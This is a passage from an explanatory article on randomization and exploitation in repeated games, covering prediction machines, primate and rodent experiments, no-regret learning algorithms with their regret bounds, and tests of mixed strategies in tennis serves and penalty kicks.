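| Longer-memory program against Shannon's machine | 57.3 to 42.7 | 113.7 to 86.3 |

Shannon's machine won 56.4% of all 2,000 rounds, far more than luck would explain. The first average is very close to Hagelbarger's figure. Breazu and colleagues caution that the original "55-45" could count either rounds or whole games. The other two rows show that Shannon's machine had patterns of its own, even though it often played at random.

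Breazu and colleagues report that the machines usually won against people as well, but they give no figures for their own program because results varied so much from person to person. Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) built a modern descendant of Shannon's machine that beat 27 of 30 volunteers. Their program estimates how many steps ahead a player is reasoning, much as Poe's schoolboy did, and keeps revising that estimate.

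### Beating a fixed habit nearly every time

Blum and Dutz show that an exploiter can win nearly every round against an opponent who follows a fixed rule with no randomness, if the exploiter knows what kind of rule it is. The opponent knows the game. The exploiter sees the opponent's moves but does not know which moves beat which and is never told who won. The games resemble rock-paper-scissors in that they are symmetric, rounds can only be won, lost or drawn, and every move beats some move and loses to another.

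The easiest opponent to exploit always plays the move that would have beaten the exploiter's last one. In rock-paper-scissors, the exploiter plays rock, paper and scissors in turn, then any fourth move, and records the opponent's reply to each of the first three in the following round. The replies are paper, scissors and rock, from which the exploiter learns both which move beats which and how to predict the opponent. After playing rock, for example, the exploiter expects paper and plays scissors. The exploiter wins every round from the fifth onwards.

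Win-stay, lose-shift takes a little longer to exploit. Blum and Dutz's opponent moves on to the next option in a fixed private order after a loss, and in one version after a draw too. The exploiter first learns this order by provoking changes, then keeps playing one move until the opponent repeats itself. An opponent that changes after both losses and draws repeats a move only if it has just won, so the repeated move must beat the exploiter's. After doing this for every move, the exploiter knows the opponent's next choice and how to beat it. In a game with n moves, the exploiter fails to win at most 2n² − 2n + 1 rounds, or 13 rounds for three moves, however long the match goes on.

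Blum and Dutz also defeat an opponent who believes in the gambler's fallacy and so expects the exploiter's least-used move to be "due". In a game with three moves, the exploiter wins every round from the ninth onward. An opponent using fictitious play, who counts the exploiter's past moves and plays the best response to that tally, also loses eventually. The exploiter can steer the tally and then predict the response, although the bound on the length of the learning phase grows exponentially with the number of moves.

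An opponent who always plays the same move is safe from this exploiter, because the opponent's play gives no clue to what would beat it. Anyone who knew the rules of the game would beat that opponent at once. A more serious limit is that all the results depend on the opponent never randomising. Blum and Dutz expect that an exploiter may be unable to win even most of the rounds against an opponent who does.

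### Do people notice a bad mixture?

In *Do We Detect and Exploit Mixed Strategy Play by Opponents?*, Shachat and Swarthout (2003) tested instead whether people could exploit a computer. In their game, a lopsided version of matching pennies, a pursuer wins 1 point from an evader if both choose left, 2 points if both choose right, and nothing if they differ. At equilibrium, each side chooses left two-thirds of the time, and the pursuer wins 2/3 of a point per round on average.

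Shachat and Swarthout had 102 undergraduates play 200 rounds each against a computer that drew every move from a fixed mixture. The computer chose left with a probability between 19% and 91%, depending on the student. The students could see the full history of play, but Shachat and Swarthout did not tell them that the opponent was a computer or how it chose.

Over the last hundred rounds, 69 of the 102 students had clearly shifted towards the best response, including every student who faced a computer that chose left more than 80% of the time. On average, students earned significantly more than the equilibrium payoff when the computer was more than about 15 percentage points away from two-thirds. They mostly failed to exploit smaller deviations, partly because there was little to gain. Against an evader who chooses left 75% of the time, a pursuer who always goes left earns 0.75 a round instead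 of 0.67. At ten cents a point, perfect exploitation for 200 rounds would earn an extra $1.67. Skill also varied widely. Some students playing as evaders failed to profit from a pursuer who chose left only 30% of the time, while others in the same position earned close to the maximum.

These computers drew their moves independently, so the students needed only to notice that some moves came up more often than others. People can also exploit an opponent that learns, if it learns predictably. *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2002) reviews experiments by David Messick and Giorgio Coricelli in which people faced programs that used fictitious play. Messick's subjects earned well above the value of the game against a program that counted every past move, and even more when the program counted only the last five.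 Such programs tend to repeat one move for long stretches, until the count of their opponent's moves favours a different reply.

Designers of later learning models added chance to avoid these streaks. Shachat and Swarthout's 2002 experiment tested two of these models. Both score each move based on past payoffs and are more likely to choose moves with higher scores. Pairs of students played each other for 23 rounds, then a program secretly replaced each student's opponent. The experiment used the pursuer-evader game and a game that was not zero-sum.

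In most of the pairings, the programs detected their opponents' imbalances more reliably than people did and shifted towards the best response in close proportion, but this did not increase their earnings. In four of six comparisons the programs earned about as much against people as other people had, and in the other two they earned less. One student in the second game chose the same option in every round, and the program gave the best reply only about 70% of the time. The programs chose partly at random to avoid being predictable, which also kept them from fully exploiting what they had learned. The students did not find a way to exploit the programs.

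People's play remains patterned even when the opponent is not looking for patterns. In *Man versus Nash* (Shachat, Swarthout and Wei, 2011), 60 students played the same two games, this time against a computer that used the equilibrium mixture from round 24 onwards. In the zero-sum game, the proportions used by 20 of the 30 players differed significantly from equilibrium. Across both games, 26 of the 60 players failed a test of independence on the order of their choices. Of these, 22 had streaks that were too long, the opposite of the error that Zenith's listeners made. People inventing a sequence try to make it look mixed, whereas someone playing for money may settle on one option for a while and then try the other. In the zero-sum game, neither the proportions nor the streaks lowered players' winnings on average, because the opponent was playing the equilibrium mixture.

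Not every study finds such strong patterns. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* (2022), people played rock-paper-scissors against an unexploitable computer. As a group, their reactions to wins and losses were fairly close to random, with a small preference for rock. But resisting a habit seems to take effort. *Lose-Shift Responding in Humans Is Promoted by Increased Cognitive Load* (2018) reports that people playing against a computer that predicts their moves are more likely to switch moves after a loss when they have something else to keep in mind.

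### Monkeys against three opponents

The people in *Man versus Nash* had no reason to become less predictable. To see what happens when players do have a reason, Lee, Conroy and colleagues (2004), in *Reinforcement learning and decision making in monkeys during a competitive game*, had rhesus monkeys play against a computer, and kept the game the same while making the computer a better predictor. A monkey looked at one of two targets on a screen and received a reward only if the computer had picked the same one. Harré (2018) describes the computer's three programs in *Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games*, a later analysis of data from three monkeys.

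Algorithm 0 picked each target half the time and took no notice of the monkey.

Algorithm 1 searched the monkey's choices for patterns. It estimated how often the monkey chose each target, both overall and after each sequence of one to four earlier choices. If none of these frequencies differed significantly from 50%, the computer picked at random. Otherwise it used the significant frequency furthest from 50% and favoured the target the monkey was less likely to choose. If the computer's bias is as strong as the monkey's, a monkey that looks left 70% of the time faces a computer that picks right 70% of the time, and the monkey's chance of a reward falls from 50% to 42%.

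Algorithm 2 ran the same tests but also took the monkey's past rewards into account, so it could detect habits such as returning to a target that had just been rewarded. The monkeys in Harré's data each played about 35,000 to 70,000 rounds against Algorithm 1 and about 28,000 to 46,000 against Algorithm 2.

Against Algorithm 0, the monkeys favoured one target and past rounds influenced their choices, but neither bias reduced their rewards. When Algorithm 1 exploited such biases, the monkeys chose the targets more evenly and relied less on their previous choices. *Neural correlates of economic game playing*, a review of this research, reports that they still tended to repeat a choice after a win and switch after a loss.

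Algorithm 1 could not detect that habit. The monkey wins when it matches the computer, so staying after a win and switching after a loss both mean choosing what the computer chose in the previous round. While the computer picks at random, the monkey's sequence of choices is therefore random too, and a program that examines only those choices finds nothing to exploit. By the end of the rounds against Algorithm 1, the previous round almost completely determined one monkey's next choice, according to Harré's measurements, but the monkey lost nothing by being so predictable.

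Algorithm 2 used both the monkey's choices and its rewards, which together reveal the computer's previous choice, the one a monkey could copy. Lee and colleagues report that over thousands of trials against this algorithm, the monkeys' reliance on the previous round shrank substantially but did not disappear. Harré also found a weak influence from two rounds back. He doubts that the main habit should be called win-stay, lose-shift, because in this game no record of choices can distinguish that strategy from copying the computer's previous choice.

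The monkeys became less predictable in the ways that the computer exploited and kept their other habits. Lee and colleagues think that ordinary reinforcement learning explains this. The monkeys repeated choices that had been rewarded, and as Algorithm 2 made each pattern less rewarding, they repeated it less. This account doesn't require a monkey to have a sense of randomness or to aim for it. Brain recordings fit this account. In *Prefrontal cortex and decision making in a mixed-strategy game*, Barraclough, Conroy and Lee (2004) found neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex whose activity reflected past choices, past rewards and combinations of the two, which is the information that such learning needs.

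The Yale Daily News describes a later experiment in which monkeys played for tokens against a computer programmed to exploit their response to reward and punishment. The monkeys still raised their earnings over time by departing from their simple habits and countering the computer's strategy.

### Rats that stop learning from results

Tervo and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, had rats play against computer programs that predicted their choices. Against programs like those the monkeys had faced, the rats also used the history of play to try to out-predict the computer. Against a stronger program that they could not beat this way, they switched to choices that looked random and did not depend on which earlier choices had been rewarded.

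A monkey that learns from rewards keeps some link between the last result and the next choice, and a good enough predictor can find it. The rats instead chose without regard to past results, which also left them unable to notice a weakness in the opponent. That makes sense only against an opponent too strong to exploit. Tervo and colleagues traced the switch between strategies to a circuit in which signals from the locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the brainstem, suppress the normal activity of the anterior cingulate cortex. By manipulating that input, they could move rats from one strategy to the other.

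## How a learner can adapt without being predicted

The rats in Tervo's experiment evaded a strong predictor by ignoring past results. A player can keep learning and still be hard to predict if it uses past play to set the probabilities of its moves, then chooses each move by a new random draw. Researchers first developed rules of this kind in the 1950s, after a simpler rule failed.

### Fictitious play and an opponent who copies it

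In 1951, George Brown proposed fictitious play, in which a player counts the opponent's past moves and plays the best response to those counts. The rule involves no randomness, so anyone who knows it and has seen the same rounds can predict the player's next move.

Suppose the learner in matching pennies wins by matching. It shows whichever face the opponent has shown more often, and heads when the tally is level. The opponent does the same calculation and shows the other face:

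| Round | Opponent's record (heads–tails) | Learner | Opponent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–0 | heads | tails | opponent |
| 2 | 0–1 | tails | heads | opponent |
| 3 | 1–1 | heads | tails | opponent |
| 4 | 1–2 | tails | heads | opponent |

This continues for the whole match. After 1,000 rounds the learner has lost every one, although showing heads every time would have won 500. That difference between what the learner earned and what the best single fixed choice would have earned over the same rounds is its *regret*. Any other deterministic rule does as badly against an opponent who can simulate it. One of the two faces always matches at least half of the opponent's moves, so a learner who loses every round has a regret of at least half the rounds.

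Tossing a coin when the tally is level helps only a little. The opponent then wins half the level rounds and all the others, or three-quarters overall. An opponent who knew how Shannon's machine worked could win the same share against it.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that if both players in a two-player zero-sum game use fictitious play, the frequencies of their moves converge to equilibrium strategies. Single moves can still be easy to predict, and the theorem does not cover an opponent who uses some other rule. In the table above, each player has shown heads exactly half the time after every even-numbered round, as in equilibrium, yet the learner has lost every point. Fictitious play is reasonable for computing an equilibrium, but a player who uses it does badly against someone who knows the rule.

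### Adding chance to the record

James Hannan published a remedy in 1957. Before each choice, the learner adds a random number to each move's past total and picks the move with the highest sum. In the penny game, suppose each face's total is the number of rounds it would have won, and the random numbers lie anywhere between 0 and 45. A face that leads by one round is then chosen 52% of the time, whereas fictitious play would always choose it. A face that leads by 20 is chosen 85% of the time, and one that leads by 45 or more is always chosen. The random numbers often outweigh small leads, which an opponent can create at will, but rarely outweigh large ones. Their range has to grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, and 45 suits a match of about 1,000.

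The *multiplicative-weights* rule gets a similar effect by setting the probabilities directly. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, adapted it to games from an earlier prediction method of Littlestone and Warmuth. A survey by Arora, Hazan and Kale treats algorithms from several fields as versions of the same update. It works like this:

1. Give each of the N moves a weight of 1.
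2. In each round, draw a move at random, with each move's probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. After the round, work out what each move would have lost, as a number between 0 and 1, and multiply its weight by e^(−η × loss).

The learning rate η is a positive number that controls how quickly the learner reacts. The learner does not need to know the payoff table, as long as it can see after each round how much each move would have lost.

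For two moves and 1,000 rounds, a good choice of η is about 0.074, so a losing face keeps about 93% of its weight. The learner's odds then depend on how far one face leads in the opponent's record:

| Lead of tails over heads | Learner's chance of showing tails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 51.9% |
| 10 | 67.8% |
| 30 | 90.3% |
| 60 | 98.9% |

### The regret bound

Let L be the learner's total expected loss over T rounds and L\* the total loss of the best fixed move. The proof follows the sum of all the weights. If the learner's expected loss in a round is ℓ, that round multiplies the sum by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8), by an inequality due to Hoeffding. After T rounds, the sum is therefore at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). It also cannot be smaller than the weight of the best move alone, which is e^(−ηL\*). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

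L − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is the cost of learning slowly and the second is the cost of reacting too strongly. They are equal when η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound becomes

L − L\* ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

With two moves and 1,000 rounds, that bound is √(500 × 0.693), or about 18.6. In matching pennies, a loss of 1 means losing the round, and always playing the better of the two faces would lose at most 500 rounds. So the learner will lose at most about 519 rounds on average, even to an opponent who knows the rule and has watched every move, whereas fictitious play lost all 1,000.

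Unlike the even mixture, the learner also profits from weak opponents. Over 1,000 rounds against someone who shows heads 60% of the time, it loses at most about 419 on average, while the even mixture loses 500. The bound on how many more rounds it loses than the best fixed move grows slowly with the number of moves, reaching about 59 for a thousand moves over the same 1,000 rounds. As a share of the match, the bound shrinks as the match gets longer. Over a million rounds of matching pennies, it is about 589 rounds, or 0.06%.

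### Why the draw must be fresh and hidden

Freund and Schapire let the opponent choose each move knowing the learner's current probabilities and everything that has happened so far. The proof still works because the inequality for each round holds for any losses, however the opponent arrived at them. It only requires the opponent to choose before seeing which move the learner draws, since randomizing gives no protection against an opponent who already knows the move.

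The learner also needs to draw a new random number each round. Suppose it drew one number between 0 and 1 at the start of the match and showed heads whenever its probability of heads was above that number. The opening probability is 0.5, so if the learner shows heads in round 1, the number must be below 0.5. The opponent then knows the learner will show heads whenever its probability of heads is 0.5 or more. Further moves narrow the range, and soon the opponent can predict nearly every move. Hannan's noise has the same weakness if the learner draws it only once, since an adaptive opponent can gradually work it out.

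The bound holds on average over the learner's random draws. In 1,000 rounds at close to even odds, luck can easily shift the result by 16 rounds either way, about as much as the bound itself.

### Two learners and a second proof of the minimax theorem

If both players have low regret, their average play must be close to equilibrium. Let g be player 1's average payoff per round, let p̄ and q̄ be the two players' mixtures averaged over all rounds, and suppose that neither player's regret exceeds r per round. Player 1 did almost as well as the best fixed reply to q̄, and player 2 did almost as well as the best fixed reply to p̄:

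max over p of p′Aq̄ − r ≤ g ≤ min over q of p̄′Aq + r.

The left end is at least min max p′Aq − r, since q̄ is only one of the mixtures player 2 could have used. The right end is at most max min p′Aq + r for the same reason. So min max exceeds max min by at most 2r. With multiplicative weights, r shrinks towards zero as the match gets longer. Since min max and max min depend only on the payoff table, they must be equal, which is the minimax theorem.

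This proof needs no linear programming. Freund and Schapire's own version has one learner and an opponent who always picks the most damaging reply. The journal paper *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999) repeats that version and also presents the rule as a way to solve games approximately. In the lopsided penny game, where a match on heads is worth 2 points, player 1's average mixture over 100,000 rounds between two such learners guarantees at least 0.189 points per round, compared with the game's value of 0.2. Many poker programs find their strategies by a related method.

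Unlike Robinson's theorem, the low-regret guarantee covers every opponent, and the convergence follows from that guarantee. The mixture in any single round can still be some way from equilibrium, so a player should keep and reuse the average across rounds.

### What an opponent who knows the rule can still gain

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies an opponent who knows that the other side is a low-regret learner and plans accordingly. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's total winnings above the value of the game can't exceed the learner's regret. Because that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the opponent's extra gain per round approaches zero.

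The learner can still expect to lose more than half the rounds. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, show that in matching pennies the opponent can use the same alternation that defeated fictitious play. When the opponent has shown heads and tails equally often, the learner plays each with equal probability, and the opponent shows tails. The learner now leans towards tails, so the opponent shows heads, which evens the count again. With η at 0.074, the learner leans by playing tails 51.9% of the time, and expects to lose about 509 rounds in 1,000. The excess of about 9 rounds is half of what the bound allows. A larger η makes the lean stronger, and in the limit the rule becomes fictitious play with ties broken by a coin toss, which loses three-quarters of the rounds.

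If η is very small, an informed opponent can instead gain by repeating an equilibrium mixture while the learner is still finding out which replies are bad. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, show for a broad family of learning rules that this gain is proportional to the number of bad replies divided by η, and that the gain from alternating is proportional to ηT in most games. In matching pennies, the gain from repeating the equilibrium is zero because neither face is a bad reply to the even mixture. In general, the learner does best by balancing the two gains, with η proportional to 1/√T, but still loses an amount of order √T. A player who already knows the equilibrium can avoid this loss by playing it.

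Errors in the learner's records do not reliably protect it from exploitation either. For example, a goalkeeper who leans towards a kicker's favourite side may be relying on faulty scouting reports. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, found that an opponent who never sees the errors can often still profit by anticipating the learner's average response. In matching pennies, with a learning rate that falls as 1/√t, the opponent's gain is again of order √T.

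Outside zero-sum games, the opponent can gain much more. Deng and colleagues give an example in which the learner has three moves. The opponent's payoff comes first, and δ is a small positive number:

| | Learner: left | Learner: middle | Learner: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent: top** | 0, δ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Opponent: bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the opponent announced a mixture and the learner best-responded to it, the opponent could get no more than 0. Instead, the opponent plays top for the first half of the match. Left builds up a slight lead in the learner's totals, and middle falls far behind. The opponent then plays bottom for the second half, and left's lead soon disappears. Middle is now the best reply, but it needs the whole second half to make up its losses. Right therefore has the highest total for most of that time, so the learner plays it and the opponent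 collects 2 points a round. The opponent averages almost 1 point per round over the whole match, however long the match is.

Deng and colleagues also identify low *swap regret* as a defence. A learner has low swap regret if, for each of its moves, it could not have gained much by switching to another move in every round where it played that one. Against such a learner, the opponent earns essentially no more than it could by announcing a mixture in advance. Finding the best plan against a learner can also be computationally hard. Assos and colleagues prove this for fictitious play in games that are not zero-sum, and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) has a hardness result for low-regret learners. This difficulty offers little protection in matching pennies, where the opponent only has to alternate.

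### Misleading an observer on purpose

In these examples the opponent steers a learner to win more, but a player who is being watched can also steer the observer in self-defence. Villacorta, Pelta and Lamata (2012), in *Forgetting as a way to avoid deception in a repeated imitation game*, study an agent who chooses among five actions with different payoffs while an observer tries to guess each choice. If the guess is right, the observer gets 1 and the agent gets nothing. If it is wrong, the agent gets the payoff of the chosen action and the observer gets nothing. The game is not zero-sum, and the observer does not know the agent's payoffs.

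An observer who always guessed the agent's most frequent action would be as easy to avoid as fictitious play. Villacorta and colleagues therefore have the observer guess at random, naming each action as often as the agent has used it so far. If the agent always plays action j with probability αⱼ, the observer will come to guess it with the same probability, and the agent's average payoff is

Σ αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)pⱼ,

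where pⱼ is the payoff of action j. For payoffs of 2.5, 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, one of the sets they tested, the best fixed mixture uses the actions about 41%, 27%, 21%, 11% and 0% of the time. It earns about 0.99 per round, or 40% of what the agent could earn unobserved.

The agent can earn more in total by accepting lower payoffs early on. Suppose that in a match of 500 rounds it avoids the best action for the first 250 and mixes the other four, earning only about 0.54 per round, then plays the best action every time. At the switch, the observer has no record of that action, so its chance of guessing correctly starts at zero and rises to only 50% by the end. The agent earns about 569 in total, compared with 497 from the best fixed mixture.

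Villacorta and colleagues used an optimiser to choose the mixtures and switching times for plans with up to four periods. In all 15 sets of payoffs, the changing plans beat the best fixed mixture, and they gained most where one action was worth far more than the rest. In some of the four-period plans, the agent played only the best action in the last period.

The deception works because the observer gives old rounds as much weight as new ones. When Villacorta and colleagues limited the observer's memory to the last 30 rounds, the same plans did worse for every set of payoffs. In the three sets where the best action was worth the most, the agent's earnings fell to about 20% of the maximum, half of what the simple fixed mixture earns in the example above. Against the two-stage plan, such an observer would guess every move correctly starting 30 rounds after the switch. If the agent had known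 the length of the memory, it could have planned to switch more often.

The plans were much safer against an observer who ignored the record and guessed with the equilibrium probabilities. The agent then earned almost as much as its equilibrium mixture would have earned. By the indifference condition, the order in which the agent plays the actions in that mixture hardly matters against such an observer. The large losses came from relying on a wrong model of how the observer learns.

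*Automatic Design of Deterministic Sequences of Decisions for a Repeated Imitation Game*, by Villacorta, Quesada and Pelta, uses a variant where each choice affects which situation comes up next, and replaces the agent's mixtures with a fixed list of 500 actions. The lists earned more than unchanging mixtures for nearly all the payoff sets, though usually less than mixtures that changed over time. A list without randomness could do this well only because the observer counted actions and ignored their order.

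## Tennis serves and penalty kicks

Professional athletes have good reason to be unpredictable. Their opponents study them, the prizes are large, and a tennis player may serve more than a hundred times in one match, choosing where to aim each time. Economists have used such contests to test whether experts play the mixed strategies that game theory prescribes.

### Equal success and independent order

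The exact payoffs of a serve or a penalty kick are unknown, so researchers usually cannot calculate the equilibrium probabilities and compare them with a player's choices. Instead, they test two predictions of equilibrium play. The options a player mixes between should succeed equally often, by the indifference condition, and the order of the choices should contain no pattern that an opponent could exploit.

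A penalty kick shows why the success rates should be equal when the frequencies need not be. The ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper has to pick a side without waiting to see where it goes. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 penalties from professional football, mostly in Spain, Italy and England. Kickers have a natural side, which is the goalkeeper's right for a right-footed kicker. Counting the few central kicks as natural, the kickers scored at these rates:

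| | Goalkeeper: weaker side | Goalkeeper: natural side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker: weaker side** | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| **Kicker: natural side** | 92.9% | 69.9% |

Suppose the goalkeeper goes each way half the time. Kicks to the natural side then score 81.4% of the time and kicks to the weaker side 76.6%, so the kicker should always shoot to the natural side. The goalkeeper can prevent this by covering that side more often. If g is the chance of going to the weaker side, the two kicks succeed equally often when

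58.3g + 95.0(1 − g) = 92.9g + 69.9(1 − g),

which gives g = 42%. Every kick then has a 79.6% chance of scoring. The same calculation for the kicker gives 38.5% to the weaker side. In practice the goalkeepers went that way 42.3% of the time and the kickers 40.0%.

A goalkeeper who mixes dives correctly makes the kicker equally likely to score on either side. Researchers can therefore judge the goalkeeper's mixing from the kicker's success rates, but they have to judge the kicker's mixing from the goalkeeper's saves.

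Researchers usually test the order of a player's choices by counting runs, as Ganzfried did for rock-paper-scissors. Too many runs mean that the player switches too often, and too few mean too rarely.

### Penalty kicks

Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) studied 459 penalties from the French and Italian leagues. Their results fitted the theory's broad predictions, including that kickers choose the centre more often than goalkeepers do. But Palacios-Huerta points out that most of the kickers had taken five penalties or fewer, which is too few to test them individually.

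Palacios-Huerta tested 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each taken or faced at least 30 penalties. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of the 42 players should fail each test by chance. Three failed the test of whether their choices were equally successful, and two failed the test of whether each choice was independent of earlier ones, so as a group the players passed both.

These tests could easily miss a moderate fault in one player. With 40 kicks split 16 to 24, the two scoring rates must differ by about 25 percentage points to count as significantly different. A goalkeeper who wrongly went each way half the time would create a gap of only 5 points. Palacios-Huerta reports that the combined tests are much more sensitive. Together the kickers scored 81.1% on one side and 82.7% on the other, so any error in the goalkeepers' overall odds can be only modest.

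Patterns may also be easy to avoid in penalties, because a player is typically involved in no more than 15 to 20 a season, against changing opponents, and may not remember the last choice when making the next one. Palacios-Huerta replies that professionals keep records of past penalties, and that choices also looked independent in shootouts, where kicks come in quick succession. In *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, Sentana (2025) had junior footballers face the same opponents repeatedly and also found results consistent with the theory.

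### Tennis serves

In a tennis match, the same two players face each other over many points within a few hours. Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), recorded 3,026 first serves from ten important men's matches. They treated each match as four separate games, according to who was serving and from which side of the court, because the best mix of serves could differ among them.

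The servers won 64% of points after serving to the left and 65% after serving to the right. Only one of the 40 games failed the test of equal success, although chance alone would produce two failures. Servers often chose one direction much more than the other. From one side of the court at Wimbledon in 1974, Stan Smith served 66 times to the left and 10 times to the right, and won 68% and 70% of those points.

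The players switched direction too often for the order of their serves to be random. In the 1982 Wimbledon final, Jimmy Connors's 78 serves to John McEnroe from one side formed 49 runs (unbroken sequences of serves in the same direction), where a random order would give about 39. Five of the 40 games failed the test of independent order individually, and all 40 together failed it clearly.

Equal success rates do not prove that a player is drawing at random. Tang, Hsu and Huang (2004), in *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon?*, found that some simple rules described a significant number of top players better than equilibrium theory did. In addition, Walker and Wooders chose long matches, which may be long partly because both players mix well.

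Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, avoided that selection by using every professional match that the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system covered between March 2005 and March 2009. After cleaning, they had 465,262 serves from 3,172 matches. Their main test includes a random element, so they ran it 10,000 times on the same data. It rejected the hypothesis of equal success in only one run for men's first serves, but in 45% of runs for women's.

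In the women's matches, servers' success rates easily passed the test against receivers ranked in the better half of the sample but failed it against lower-ranked receivers. A less sensitive test without the random element did not find this difference. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men face more pressure to get the odds right because their serves are faster. A receiver who leans the wrong way too often may not win enough matches to reach the main courts.

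Statistical tests showed that both men and women switched serve direction more often than they would if each choice were independent of the last. The correlation between the directions of consecutive serves averaged −0.086 for men and −0.150 for women. For a player who serves equally often to each side, this means repeating the last direction about 46% and 42.5% of the time, respectively, instead of 50%. Higher-ranked men showed less excess switching than lower-ranked men, but ranking made no clear difference among women.

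### American football and baseball

Players in American football and baseball failed both tests. In *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, Kovash and Levitt (2009) examined 3.1 million Major League Baseball pitches and 127,885 National Football League plays, in which the attacking team chooses whether to run or pass.

In American football, a pass was worth about 0.075 points more than a run, after allowing for the teams and the state of the game. The gap was larger in the first half, when the clock matters less, so it doesn't seem to be explained by teams that are ahead running the ball to use up time. In baseball, batters did better against fastballs than against other pitches, even when Kovash and Levitt compared the same pitcher and batter at the same count of balls and strikes, so pitchers seem to have thrown too many fastballs.

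Football teams were about 10 percentage points less likely to pass after a pass than after a run. The tendency to switch was strongest after a bad play, at 14.5 points, and almost vanished after a good one, much like the win-stay, lose-shift habit that Shannon's machine exploited. Emara, Owens and colleagues (2014), in *Minimax on the gridiron*, found the same excessive switching in 3,455 games. Pitchers also switched, though less strongly, and were 4.1 points less likely to throw a fastball straight after another fastball.

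Kovash and Levitt argue that earlier studies of athletes may have supported the theory only because their samples were small. The later tennis data partly refute this objection, since the men's success rates remained equal over more than 200,000 first serves. But the objection holds for the order of the serves, where the larger sample confirmed a pattern.

### Card games in the laboratory

In Barry O'Neill's 1987 experiment, the classic laboratory comparison, 25 pairs played a card game for 105 rounds, with 5 cents for each win. Each player chose an ace, a two, a three or a joker. Player 1 won if both chose jokers or if they chose different number cards, and player 2 won otherwise. At equilibrium, both play the joker 40% of the time and each number card 20%.

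Overall, the players chose the joker 39.4% of the time, close to the theory's prediction, but individuals varied widely. One player used the joker in 16% of rounds and another in 72%. When Walker and Wooders tested O'Neill's records, 10 of the 50 players failed the test for equal success and 15 failed the test for independent order. Chance would produce two or three failures on each test. Of the 15 players who failed on order, 13 switched too often.

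James Brown and Robert Rosenthal had already challenged the favourable averages in 1990. They re-analysed the results player by player and rejected the theory about as often. They also found that players tended to switch too much, so an opponent could have used earlier rounds to help predict the next.

The opponents sometimes missed even obvious opportunities. The player who chose the joker 72% of the time was player 2, so player 1 could win most rounds by always playing the joker too. Player 1 won 83% of the time when playing the joker and 21% when playing a number card, but played the joker in only a third of rounds.

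If athletes mix better than students, they might have a general skill that carries over to laboratory games. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) reported that professional footballers played close to equilibrium in two such games, O'Neill's and a simpler one. Levitt, List and Reiley (2010) could not reproduce the result with professional footballers or world-class poker players. Wooders (2010) re-examined Palacios-Huerta and Volij's data and, as Gauriot and colleagues report, argued that their footballers had not played as the theory predicts.

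The evidence for a general skill at randomising is therefore weak. This does not undermine the results from real penalties, because a kicker may have learned to take penalties without learning that general skill. Years of seeing which kicks go in can teach a player how often to aim each way, but that experience is little help in a new card game.

### How much the patterns are worth

A statistically clear pattern may be of little use to an opponent. Kovash and Levitt estimate that a football defence could save about one point per game by anticipating the switches between runs and passes, enough for roughly half an extra win per season. This estimate is too high. They assume that an average play gains 4.5 yards, and that the gain would halve if the defence were certain of the right play and rise by half if it were certain of the wrong one. A run that the defence thinks 60% likely would then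 gain 4.05 yards, but they use 3.6. They also assume that 60% of plays after a pass are runs, but runs are only 10 percentage points more common after a pass than after a run, which implies about 55% and 45%. Correcting both errors reduces the saving to about 0.02 yards per play, or an eighth of a point per game.

The baseball estimate of 10 to 15 runs per season has a similar flaw. It includes what a batter gains by expecting the right pitch but leaves out what he loses when a different pitch arrives. Correcting how often each option is used overall looks more valuable. A football team that passed 70% of the time instead of 56% would gain about 0.6 points per game, but only if defences did not adjust.

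For tennis, Gauriot and colleagues use an example in which the receiver leans left or right as the server chooses a direction. The server wins these shares of points:

| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
| **Serve to the left** | 58% | 79% |
| **Serve to the right** | 73% | 49% |

At equilibrium the receiver leans left two-thirds of the time, and the server wins 65% of points. An error large enough to explain the women's test results would mean the receiver leaned left about 65.3% of the time instead of 66.7%. A server who exploited this on every point would win 65.3% of points on serve, raising the chance of winning an otherwise even three-set match from 50% to 51.4%. Gauriot and colleagues think even this overstates the server's gain, since a real receiver would notice and adjust.

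A receiver could gain more by exploiting the excessive switching. In the same example, a receiver who always leaned away from the direction of the last serve would hold a server with the men's average correlation to about 64% of points, and one with the women's average to about 63.3%. Judging by the previous calculation, a difference of one point in a hundred on serve changes the chance of winning an even match by nearly 5 percentage points. The real gain is probably smaller, partly because short random sequences also show slightly negative correlations on average. A server who noticed the receiver's habit could also repeat the last direction, winning 79% of points on serves to the left and 73% on serves to the right.

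## Poker programs between safe play and exploitation

The rules of poker fix every payoff, whereas economists have to estimate the payoffs of a tennis serve from match results. A poker program can therefore calculate an equilibrium strategy and measure how exploitable any other strategy is. Poker also has hidden cards, and a player who bets only with strong ones reveals them by betting, so some of the randomness in good play is there to hide the hand.

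### Bluffing in Kuhn poker

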